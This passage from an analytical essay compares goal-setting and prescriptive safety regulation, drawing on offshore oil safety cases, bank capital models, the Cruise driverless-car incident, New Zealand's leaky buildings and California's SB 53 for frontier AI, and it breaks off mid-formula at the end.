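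**Hiring between the two sides.** An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid upsetting it. One who used to work there may still hold its assumptions about which hazards are serious, even with no plan to return. Specialists often move between government and industry. Wilkinson left the HSE in 2001, helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, worked for an oil company from 2005 to 2009, and then became a consultant who advised both oil firms and a US agency investigating an oil disaster. Nothing suggests that this biased him, and one person could probably not have learned so much about both sides any other way.

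Some incentives favour strictness. A company may want to hire an official known for being demanding, because such a person knows how to satisfy other demanding officials. But when a technology is new, only a few firms may employ anyone who understands it. The regulator then has to recruit from the firms it oversees, and its staff have few other places to work afterwards.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Rules on gifts and later employment address material rewards, but they don't help a regulator assess a 600-page document. Hiring more experts does, but it may also increase the number of officials who think like the industry. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Future of Regulatory Systems* lists powerful companies and gaps in expertise as separate weaknesses, and warns that disruptive change can make both worse.

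### Steinzor's argument against safety cases

The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a vast oil spill. Many people then urged the United States to adopt the British system. Steinzor thought this would be a mistake, mainly because outsiders could not check what firms and officials had agreed.

British safety cases were confidential. Only company managers, their consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives could see them. American pollution permits, by contrast, are open to the public. Steinzor added that Britain had no independent auditor of offshore regulation comparable to those in the United States. If the HSE accepted a weak argument, academics and campaigners therefore had little chance of finding out.

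Steinzor also objected that British firms calculated their own risks, often with the help of consultants. Each firm's calculation became part of the case for its own installation, whereas American agencies generally do their own analysis and then write a rule for the whole industry. She doubted that work done by specialists far from the platform would change how people on it behaved.

Some of her criticisms of the British numbers are less convincing. HSE guidance treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the highest tolerable risk for a worker, which she considered far too lax. But firms below that limit still had to meet the ALARP test. She also compared the British figure of £1 million per life with the $8.8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using. But elsewhere in the article she says the British limit on spending was generally six times the value of a life.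 That would have been about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

Steinzor's evidence that acceptance had become routine came partly from a change in the rules, which she saw as a relaxation. Until 2005, firms had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. After that, they had to resubmit only when they made a major change, and otherwise reviewed their own safety cases every five years. According to Paterson, the HSE had found that resubmission was burdensome and achieved less each time. That explanation partly supports Steinzor, since resubmission may have achieved less because it had become a formality.

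She had stronger evidence from an HSE inspection programme. Its 2007 report covered about 100 installations, and inspectors judged the general physical condition of the plant to be poor at more than half of them. The ventilation systems that should seal the temporary refuge against gas and smoke failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. One operator had used the same performance standard on all its installations although their equipment differed. Accepting the safety cases had not ensured that the refuges would work.

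Critics sometimes call this "paper safety". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod aircraft, said safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security.

Steinzor calls the British system a mixture of performance-based regulation and "voluntary self-regulation", though she does not say outright that firms certified themselves. The system was not voluntary, and the HSE could reject a case. The Center for Progressive Reform, a campaign group of which she was president, was less careful, treating the British model simply as self-regulation in a website post, *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*. The sceptics' conclusion depends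 on a more specific claim, that a regulator can have the power to reject a case and still not know enough to use it.

Staffing affects this too. Steinzor counted 55 American inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, or one for every 64. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) gave a ratio of 1 to 56 for the United States and about 1 to 3 for Britain. To match Britain, the American regulator would have needed nearly 1,200 inspectors. Steinzor thought that Congress would never fund them and that, without them, safety cases would be worse than useless because they would distract from better measures. She wanted the best available fail-safe equipment, public documents, and lawsuits severe enough to get senior managers' attention.

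### The reply from British experience

John Paterson, of the University of Aberdeen, answered her in the same issue of the *Boston College Environmental Affairs Law Review*. He agreed that the problems found in 2007 were deeply worrying and could have led to a serious accident. But he blamed how firms and the regulator had carried out the policy, not the safety case itself, and asked what would replace it.

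Britain had already tried detailed rules offshore. After the *Sea Gem* sank, Parliament passed an Act in 1971 that allowed ministers to write them. Ministers did not finish the full set until 1980, and the rules on controlling wells came last, five years after oil began to flow from the large Forties field. These rules were in force when Piper Alpha exploded. Paterson thought the industry had since become so complex that writing complete rules for it was "an impossible task for any regulator".

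He wanted the regulator to concentrate on what a firm was failing to see, especially when concern about cost might be affecting its judgement. He thought this much simpler than writing the rules. He is probably right in one respect, because an inspector can find a single gap without understanding the whole platform. But to accept a safety case, the regulator has to judge that no serious gap remains, which takes far more knowledge. If officials know too little to write the rules, they may also know too little to make that judgement.

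The inspection report supports both sides. It shows that installations with accepted safety cases could still have neglected equipment, as Steinzor said. But the regulator's own inspectors found the neglect by going offshore and testing equipment, and the HSE published the results. A thoroughly captured regulator would probably not have done that. The main structures and the pipes and vessels holding oil and gas were also in reasonably good condition.

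Steinzor's other evidence is weaker. She asked how BP, with its long experience of British safety cases, could have failed so badly in the Gulf. But BP was operating there under American rules, so its failure is little evidence of how it would have behaved under British supervision. The American regulator she described as captive to the industry had mainly been enforcing detailed rules, as had the British department that worried the Burgoyne dissenters.

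### Informed but close, or distant but ignorant

*The Risk of Risk Regulation* (Lodge and Hood, 2024), an essay in a Springer volume on relations between regulators and firms in high-hazard industries, describes a dilemma behind such disputes. A regulator who is close to a firm can draw on its expertise and learn how its plant really works. For example, an inspector who talks to the engineers every week will hear about the gauge that reads high in cold weather. But closeness can also bring shared assumptions and job offers, and the public may stop believing that the regulator is independent. A distant regulator avoids much of this but may never learn about problems like the faulty gauge.

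Lodge and Hood identify four remedies that have recurred over the past thirty years. Engineers can build safety into the equipment, as with the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Governments can create better regulators, or other bodies to oversee them. Citizens can take part in decisions. Courts can hold firms strictly liable, so that a victim need not prove that the firm intended harm or was careless.

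Steinzor's proposals cover three of these: fail-safe equipment, documents that outsiders can read, and legal liability. All three would let the regulator keep more distance from the firm, but they would still require knowledge of the technology. Someone has to understand a new technology well enough to specify a fail-safe device for it. Outsiders who read a published safety case lack the same evidence that officials lack, although there are more of them and some may be experts with no stake in the industry. Liability requires less advance knowledge, but a victim still has to show what caused the harm, and a firm may not survive to pay for a very large disaster.

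The remaining remedy is a better regulator, which would have to be informed without becoming too close to the firm. Lodge and Hood doubt that anyone will resolve this dilemma in the next thirty years.

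## The case for goal-setting under a strong regulator

The third position holds that goal-setting works if the regulator is both informed and independent, a combination Lodge and Hood doubt anyone can achieve. Its supporters agree with the other two sides that the developer knows the technology best and will present its evidence in a favourable light. They would therefore require the firm to persuade an official who can refuse it permission to operate. The firm then has to share some of its knowledge to get approval. An official who does not follow a step in the argument can withhold approval until the firm explains it, so the official's ignorance delays the firm instead of helping it.

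After the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, Hopkins explained what such a system needs to Americans who were considering the British approach. He found that explaining it brought out conditions that people in Britain and Australia took for granted. He listed five features and argued that a working system needs all of them, but by his count the United States had two in 2012.

### Hopkins's five features

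One of the regime's requirements was that firms manage hazards systematically, by listing them and planning controls. This puts what a firm's engineers know into a form an outsider could read, although nothing described so far requires the firm to share it with outsiders.

The United States was also beginning to involve the workforce, at least on paper. In a safety case regime, both the firm and visiting inspectors must consult the workers' elected representatives, which gives the regulator a second source of information about the plant. A safety representative might mention that a fire pump listed in the case has been out of service for a month. According to Hopkins, unions often complain that these requirements don't work well in practice.

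American law did not require firms to justify their hazard controls to the regulator. Firms wrote hazard management plans, but no official judged the plans before work began. When a firm has to justify its choices, an official can spot a poor reason for choosing a cheaper control without knowing in advance which control is best.

Hopkins also says a safety case regime needs a competent, independent and well-funded regulator. Without expert scrutiny, accepting a safety case becomes a formality. He says many governments have made the serious error of passing a safety case law and assuming that this was enough.

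The last feature is a general duty of care, usually in the form of ALARP. Under this duty, the regulator does not have to foresee each hazard and write a rule for it. A firm that overlooks a hazard a reasonable operator would have found is in breach, even if no official had thought of it either.

Hopkins uses a dispute over BP's Texas City refinery to show what happens without such a duty. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in new fines after an earlier disaster there, partly because existing pressure-relief valves did not meet a standard published by the American Petroleum Institute. BP's lawyers replied that the standard was only a recommendation, and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Under a British-style duty, a court would instead have asked whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

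American law did contain a general duty, but it covered only hazards that were causing death or serious harm or were likely to. That wording suits repetitive strain injuries better than explosions. Suppose a fault leads to an explosion only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in 100. The chance of an explosion after the fault is then one in a million. If the firm removes one safeguard, it rises to one in 10,000, which is a hundred times greater but still far from "likely".

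Hopkins credits the British duty with making fire protection better on rigs in British waters than on those in the Gulf of Mexico. His source is a paper by a former Shell auditor, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect.

### Why the regulator costs more, and why rules remain

A traditional inspector checks that equipment works and that documents are up to date. Hopkins wants inspectors to audit the plant against the firm's own argument, often using a "bowtie" diagram. The diagram shows an accident, such as a blowout, in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Each line connecting them shows the controls that should interrupt that path. The inspector picks a control and goes to see whether it is in place and works.

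Choosing which controls to test requires a good understanding of how accidents happen. People who have it could also work for the company. Hopkins concludes that governments must pay such people much more than they have traditionally paid inspectors. He argues for this to secure competent staff, but higher pay would also weaken one mechanism of capture, since a well-paid official has less to gain from a job offer.

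He contrasts this with a remark attributed to James Watson, then director of the US offshore regulator: "We will do very few audits ourselves." Watson feared that companies would leave safety to the government if they could rely on its audits. Ballantyne worried about the same thing in New Zealand. Hopkins thought the American agency was declining to do the work that a safety case regime depends on.

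Hopkins also calls it a misconception that goal-setting abolishes prescription. A firm has to state in its safety case which technical standards it will follow, and the regulator can then enforce them. Much of the prescriptive detail remains, but the firm proposes it and can fit it to the installation. Governments can also keep writing rules, for instance about which incidents a firm must report. Officials can write such rules without understanding the technology nearly as well as the firm does.

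### What the accident record can show

Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, finds only thin evidence that safety case regimes prevent disasters. In the 1980s, two offshore disasters with large loss of life occurred in British and Norwegian waters within eight years. There were none in the following 25 years, when both countries had safety case regimes or something close to them. At the earlier rate, there would have been about six.

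As Hopkins says, the numbers are too small to conclude much from. If the danger had stayed constant for all 33 years, the chance of two disasters both falling in the first eight would be about 6 per cent. He also mentions an empty Norwegian platform that sank in 1991. If that counts as a third disaster, the chance of at least two falling in the early period rises to about 15 per cent. Both figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the early period begins with one disaster and ends with the other.

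When the European Commission proposed safety case rules for the whole European Union, it assumed that Britain's regime had halved the risk of major accidents, because injuries and deaths had fallen by half. Hopkins supported the policy but rejected this inference. Firms with excellent injury records have suffered disasters, since preventing falls and preventing explosions are different tasks.

He put more weight on leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to explosions. The larger leaks in British waters fell by at least half after 1992, although the Commission noted that the improvement had stopped by about 2006. Norway had fewer fires, collisions, deaths and losses of well control than the United States between 2007 and 2009, but about twice as many reported injuries. These comparisons favour the North Sea regimes, but they cannot separate the effect of a strong regulator from that of better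 equipment or different working habits.

### Using the firm's own inspectors

Even a well-paid inspectorate cannot watch every firm all the time. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist Braithwaite (1982) proposed that the state should use the firm's own inspectors and protect them from the firm's management. He had interviewed more than 200 senior executives of multinational companies and many officials. At one drug factory in Australia, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice.

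The company's inspectors could also do things an official could not. One manager suspected that laboratory staff were recording weak batches of a drug as full strength, so he slipped understrength samples into their work to see whether they would report them. An American executive told Braithwaite that employees had instructions to answer only what government inspectors asked. The same employees had to answer any question from the company's own inspectors.

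Braithwaite argued that firms may be more able than the state to regulate their own conduct without being more willing to do so. Under his scheme, each company would write safety rules for its own circumstances. A government agency would hear comments from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence. If managers overruled the company's inspectors, its compliance director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability.

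Government inspectors would then spend most of their time checking that the internal inspectors were independent and tough, partly by looking at how many violators each company disciplined. That takes less technical knowledge than inspecting the plant, though a company could improve its figures by punishing trivial breaches. The scheme helps less with approving the rules, because the agency must still recognise weak ones.

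### The power to refuse, and a third party to watch it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and Ian Ayres, an American law professor, recommend an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through increasingly severe penalties if the firm resists. They argue that the more severe the final penalty, the less often the regulator will have to go beyond persuasion.

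Ayres and Braithwaite based this partly on research into 96 Australian agencies. They called one group "benign big guns" because these agencies had enormous powers, such as stopping production on an oil rig or keeping a new drug off the market, and almost never used them. The data could not show whether these agencies regulated well. British water pollution inspectors, whose fines were tiny, bluffed to seem similarly powerful, which left them vulnerable to any firm prepared to go to court.

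When critics complain that regulators hardly ever reject a safety case, supporters can reply that firms may improve their cases because rejection would be so costly. But a captured regulator would also hardly ever reject a case, and the two situations look the same from outside.

In *Tripartism*, first published in 1991, Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the conditions in which inspectors and firms learn to cooperate also encourage capture and corruption. Governments can guard against both by rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion or making one agency cover several industries, but each measure also makes cooperation harder.

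Their solution was to involve a third party, such as a union or an environmental group. It would see all the information the regulator sees and join its negotiations with the firm. If the regulator let the firm off too lightly, the third party could take the firm to court itself. This would also answer part of Steinzor's objection to confidential safety cases, because at least one outsider would have read them.

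In the earlier refuge wall example, an inspector's silence was worth £9 million to the firm when someone else had a 10 per cent chance of discovering the problem. If giving the inspector's findings to a union raised that chance to 60 per cent, silence would be worth only £4 million. The union might never have to go to court, because its access to the findings would already leave the firm with less to gain from influencing the inspector.

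Third parties can delay decisions, and they have interests of their own. Braithwaite's 1982 article cites figures on American nuclear construction permits, which took an average of six months in 1973 when only the applicant took part and 29 months when an objector had full standing. A union may put jobs before safety, and a campaign group may want publicity. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critical review of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they underrated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving some of these groups regulatory powers was therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical.

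Novelty makes it harder to find a suitable third party. Workers on an oil platform know the equipment well enough to object, and they have a motive to because they bear the risk. With a new technology, the people at risk may all be outside the firm, and perhaps no one outside it understands the technology.

### Principles first for frontier AI

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied the conditional position to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. They recommended that the law begin with broad principles, such as that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as the categories of information developers must report.

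The principles would come with close oversight. Regulators would have powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and might require a safety case before a developer released a new model. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices, which would give them a lot of information but, as the Burgoyne dissenters would have pointed out, would also lead them to share many of the developers' assumptions. Independent third parties would test models for dangerous abilities and check whether companies followed their own policies.

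Meanwhile, governments would urgently have to build up enough expertise for regulators to judge a safety case without outside help. The rules would become more specific as good practice became clearer. This is the reverse of what happened in the North Sea, where goals replaced detailed rules. Paterson thought the offshore industry had grown too complex for complete rules, so a maturing technology may not become easier to write rules for.

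The recommendations rest on seven assumptions:

- **A.** The risks of frontier AI change quickly, and people understand them poorly.
- **B.** Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- **C.** Frontier developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- **D.** The developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- **E.** Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
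- **F.** Regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.
- **G.** Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants.

Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. Both are reasons not to fix the details yet. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, because these companies employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. The case also rests on the companies' size, since only a handful build such models and they have billions of dollars behind them. Developers' interests may conflict with the public's, which calls for close supervision. But Schuett and colleagues admit that this does not settle the choice between principles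 and rules, since a company that would twist a principle in its own favour might also look for loopholes in a rule.

The case for goal-setting assumes that a regulator needs much less knowledge to judge a safety argument than to write the rule itself. Its supporters and critics agree that regulators know much less than developers, and the critics conclude that such a regulator will end up trusting the firm. If the assumption is wrong, the case cannot avoid that conclusion, and the regulator's power to refuse is of little use.

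Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. But that approach would not help much if F is the assumption that fails, because the regulator would also know too little to write good rules. It would have to learn more before it approved anything, or forbid what it could not assess. Schuett and colleagues offer no study in support of F. They say that regulators have some of the necessary expertise or soon will, that independent specialists can fill the gaps, and that assessing a practice is "significantly easier" than specifying one. We need evidence on whether this holds for a less expert regulator, and older industries have more of it than AI does.

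### California's "trust but verify"

California has tried a weaker version of this arrangement. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits of frontier AI developers. He then convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they produced, based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, followed that September.

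Each company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has begun to, must write and publish its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies and manages catastrophic risks, and the company must follow it. The Act defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

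Different people see different parts of the evidence. The public can read the framework and, when a company releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. The company may black out trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models it uses only internally. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it.

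Checking is the weakest part of the design. No official has to approve a framework or a model, and the Act does not entitle the Office of Emergency Services to see the full assessments behind the summaries. A company must describe its approach to using outside assessors but need not use any. The Attorney General can sue a company that makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for the smallest company in this group, so the strongest sanction in the enforcement pyramid is weak.

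SB 53 partly meets Hopkins's standards. It requires hazard management and gives some employees a protected way to speak, but it does not make the developer persuade anyone that its framework is adequate, and it contains no general duty to keep risk low. A company with a weak framework could comply by describing it honestly and following it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar criticism and quotes the expert report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), two further laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a state register of AI auditors by 2029.

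Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assess SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see the Act mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They argue that AI changes so fast that acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The Act therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

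Few people know this field, as the contributors' later jobs illustrate. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has gone to Anthropic and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, both of which develop frontier models.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still find three things missing. California needs more and better capacity to evaluate models. It has no answer yet to the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research completely, which could make models improve much faster than regulators can assess them. It must also make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. For example, the Act normally requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the theft of a model's parameters counts as one only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage. A company that discovered such a theft before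 it caused harm would not have to tell the state.

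## Whether developers know the hazards of a new technology and report them

A company may discover that a model has been stolen and tell no one, as SB 53 would sometimes allow, or it may not notice the theft at all. The regulator is uninformed in both cases, but the remedies differ. Penalties, inspections and whistleblower protections can bring out what a firm knows. They do much less when the firm doesn't know about the hazard either. In that case, the developer's superior knowledge is also a weaker reason for leaving the safety reasoning to it.

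Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a firm hid a hazard or did not know about it, since a firm that hid one will usually say it was unaware. Banking allows an unusually good test because a bank expresses its view of a borrower twice, in its report to the supervisor and in the interest rate it charges.

### What German banks reported and what they charged

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Until 2007 the rules put loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed requirement. An international agreement called Basel II then let banks calculate the requirement with their own statistical models. The bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a higher probability meant more capital. Supervisors had to approve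 every model, but the banks designed them and supplied the data. As in a safety case, the firm assesses its own risk, an official checks the method, and a lower estimate saves the firm money.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the banks' estimates with what later happened, using the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the models, but these were mostly the largest and made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so between 2008 and 2012 the same bank could have some loans under its own models and others still under the standard rules.

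The banks reported default probabilities for both groups. For loans under the standard rules, the estimate did not affect how much capital the bank needed, so the bank saved nothing by making it too low. These are the averages for the 45 banks:

| | Loans under the banks' own models | Loans under standard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actually defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
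| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted that the loans under their own models would be safer than the standard loans, but they turned out to be riskier. The recession at the start of the period does not seem to fully explain the error. Even honest forecasts of risk based on past data will be too low in a recession, but the estimates for the standard loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The estimates for the loans under the banks' own models were too low in all five years, including the recovery.

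The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one loan's capital requirement was set by the bank's model and the other's by the standard rules. Loan contracts usually treat a firm that defaults on one loan as defaulting on all of them, so both banks were estimating the probability of the same event. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. If a bank using the standard rules put a firm's chance of default at 1 per cent, a bank using its model would typically have reported 0.71 to 0.78 per cent.

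A bank that thought a borrower was safer would normally charge it less. But for the same firm in the same year, interest rates were about one to two percentage points higher on the loans under the banks' models. Supervisors did not see these rates. Behn and colleagues infer that the banks knew of risks they left out of their reports. This is the study's best evidence of what the banks knew, but it rests on 1,677 observations, against 50,798 for the default estimates, and the researchers had to calculate the rates from repayments and company accounts. A bank may also charge more because a borrower has nowhere else to borrow.

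The pattern of errors fits the banks' incentives. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated probability of default saves the most capital when the estimate is already low. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. Honest mistakes would explain part of this gap, because loans with mistakenly low estimates tend to fall into the bottom quarter. But honest mistakes would also make the highest estimates too high, whereas defaults in the top quarter were 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities for the same firm. If the banks had used actual default rates in the formula, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

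The banks did not cut their estimates for existing customers once a model was approved. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a cut. The problem was worse in new lending, where banks underestimated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that information requiring judgement may partly explain this. A loan officer who hears that a customer's managers are quarrelling might raise the interest rate but leave the quarrel out of the model.

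The gap between reported risk and actual losses may have more innocent explanations. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm may offer it the best terms and win the loan, so each bank ends up with the customers its model overrates. This could happen without anyone knowing, but it does not easily explain the higher interest rates. Approved models may also have been too rigid to keep up with events, but the gap was wider where banks had more discretion. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They consider their results consistent with either captured supervisors or supervisors who could not see a pattern while checking hundreds of models one at a time.

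The next version of the agreement, Basel III, limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the standard one. This is delegation above a minimum, in the terms of the earlier delegation model. Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would have been enough, because banks would adapt to those as well.

### The Cruise crash

Loan records can reveal a pattern of underreporting but not who knew what. Investigators could establish much more about Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. It reached 7 miles per hour, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned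 Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

Nothing in the official findings suggests that Cruise had foreseen this error. But by the next morning more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of its spoken summary on a video call that morning with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A technical fault stopped the part of the video showing it from playing. Cruise also left it out of a written report that afternoon,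 although NHTSA required an account of what happened after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct its account, even in a further report ten days after the accident. The California commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, waited 15 days for a full account.

Findings differ on whether Cruise intended to mislead. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and published the review. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and read more than 200,000 documents. It concluded that Cruise had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and that the evidence did not establish that the company intended to mislead. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In a later agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede,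 obstruct or influence the investigation.

California's commission did not need to determine the company's intent, because under its rules a company can mislead it by leaving out an essential fact, even unintentionally. This rule suits a regulator that has less information than the firm, since the regulator cannot easily observe the firm's intentions either.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years. Fortune (2024) reported a further $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. The California commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise more than these penalties, which totaled about $2.1 million. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped driverless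 operations nationwide and later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

Here the regulators could eventually see the missing fact because the car had recorded it and they kept asking for the video. But they had first relied on the company to point out what mattered, as regulators did with Boeing's disclosures about the 737 MAX.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Most of the people making safety decisions about New Zealand's leaky buildings did not know about the hazard. The Building Act 1991 introduced a performance-based code that required outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but let designers choose how.

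During the 1990s many of them chose a Mediterranean style, with smooth walls of plaster or fibre-cement sheet and little or no roof overhang. Builders often fixed this cladding directly to the frame. Water that entered through a crack or a badly sealed window tended to stay in these walls, whereas older timber-board walls had gaps that let damp drain and dry. In the same decade, the accepted standards began to allow frames of kiln-dried pine without the chemical treatment that had protected earlier frames from rot.

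Each change was defensible on its own. Dry timber does not rot while the wall stays dry, and a sealed wall stays dry while the seals last. Together, the changes left no protection once a seal failed, and frames rotted inside walls that looked sound. Neither the builders nor the councils that approved their plans and inspected their work generally understood what the combination would do, so the builders were not hiding a known hazard from the councils.

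In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), Peter May, a political scientist at the University of Washington, blamed the failure on inadequate accountability in the way New Zealand had set up its performance-based system. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the Department of Building and Housing that the failure had affected about 42,000 homes, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

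Better accountability would have given builders more reason to look for problems, but they would still have needed to know where to look. Similar walls had already failed on a large scale around Vancouver, where a commission of inquiry reported in 1998, and a few New Zealand specialists gave warnings before the scandal became public in 2002. Most of the people who designed and approved the houses had not learned of these failures or warnings.

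The older practice of treating timber had also protected houses against unexpected leaks, because treated timber rots more slowly when wet. A builder asked to justify untreated timber could reasonably have answered that the wall was designed to stay dry. A detailed rule can therefore preserve a useful precaution after people have forgotten the reason for it, while a system that relies on justification may not.

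### Learning about hazards together

Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, argue that regulators need a different approach when firms don't know the hazards either. They describe the traditional problem as getting information out of firms without giving them control of the rules, which assumes that firms have the information. Under what they call uncertainty, nobody can anticipate what might happen, let alone say how likely it is, so firms may have no such information to report.

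They think this has become more common because products increasingly combine parts from independent firms. At General Motors, for example, a faulty ignition switch could cause an airbag that was working as intended to switch off just as the car crashed. An expert on airbags alone could easily have missed this. The danger in the rotting houses similarly came from a combination of cladding, design and timber.

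Sabel and colleagues want regulators to organise a shared search for hazards. Firms would first have to look for hazards in their own operations and submit plans for dealing with them, much as they do in a safety case. Because this search will miss some hazards, firms would also have to report small failures that could lead to a catastrophe, trace their causes, warn others and change their designs. American airlines have had such a programme since 1997. Employees who report departures from procedure can expect lenient treatment. A committee representing the airline, the union and the federal regulator agrees on what to do, and the regulator decides if the committee cannot agree.

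An incident-reporting system can give the regulator knowledge that no single firm has. An aviation regulator, for example, can compare reports from many airlines. The American nuclear regulator reviews reports from each plant and alerts other plants that may face the same or similar hazards. Few builders in Vancouver or Auckland knew that walls were failing in both cities, but an official who had seen the failures in both would have known.

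Norway's experience offshore shows that even a respected regulator may struggle to organise this learning. Its Petroleum Safety Authority had a reputation as a model agency, free of capture. In May 2010 gas entered a well in the Gullfaks field, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. Sabel and colleagues found very similar failures to manage information behind this incident and an earlier near miss on the Snorre A platform in 2004. The industry later set up forums to study such events, but firms could choose whether to act on what they learned.

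Sabel and colleagues think uncertainty can encourage cooperation, because firms have less private knowledge to exploit and a disaster at one company damages the reputation of all. They also recognise that strong firms may want to protect their techniques and weak ones may not want to expose their failings. The Cruise crash raises another difficulty. The company learned overnight about a hazard it had apparently not foreseen, and regulators then faced the ordinary problem of getting a firm to disclose what it knew. Joint learning depends on honest reports, so it still needs penalties. Cruise's fines were all for failing to report fully, not for the crash itself, which is appropriate in a system meant to encourage reporting.

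### Delegating to a firm that is also uncertain

The earlier model of delegation assumed that the firm knew the right level of precaution, θ, exactly. Suppose instead that it has only an estimate, which is correct on average but has an error variance of v. The firm subtracts its bias, b, and builds the result. Because the errors average zero, the average squared distance from the right level is now

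b² + v.

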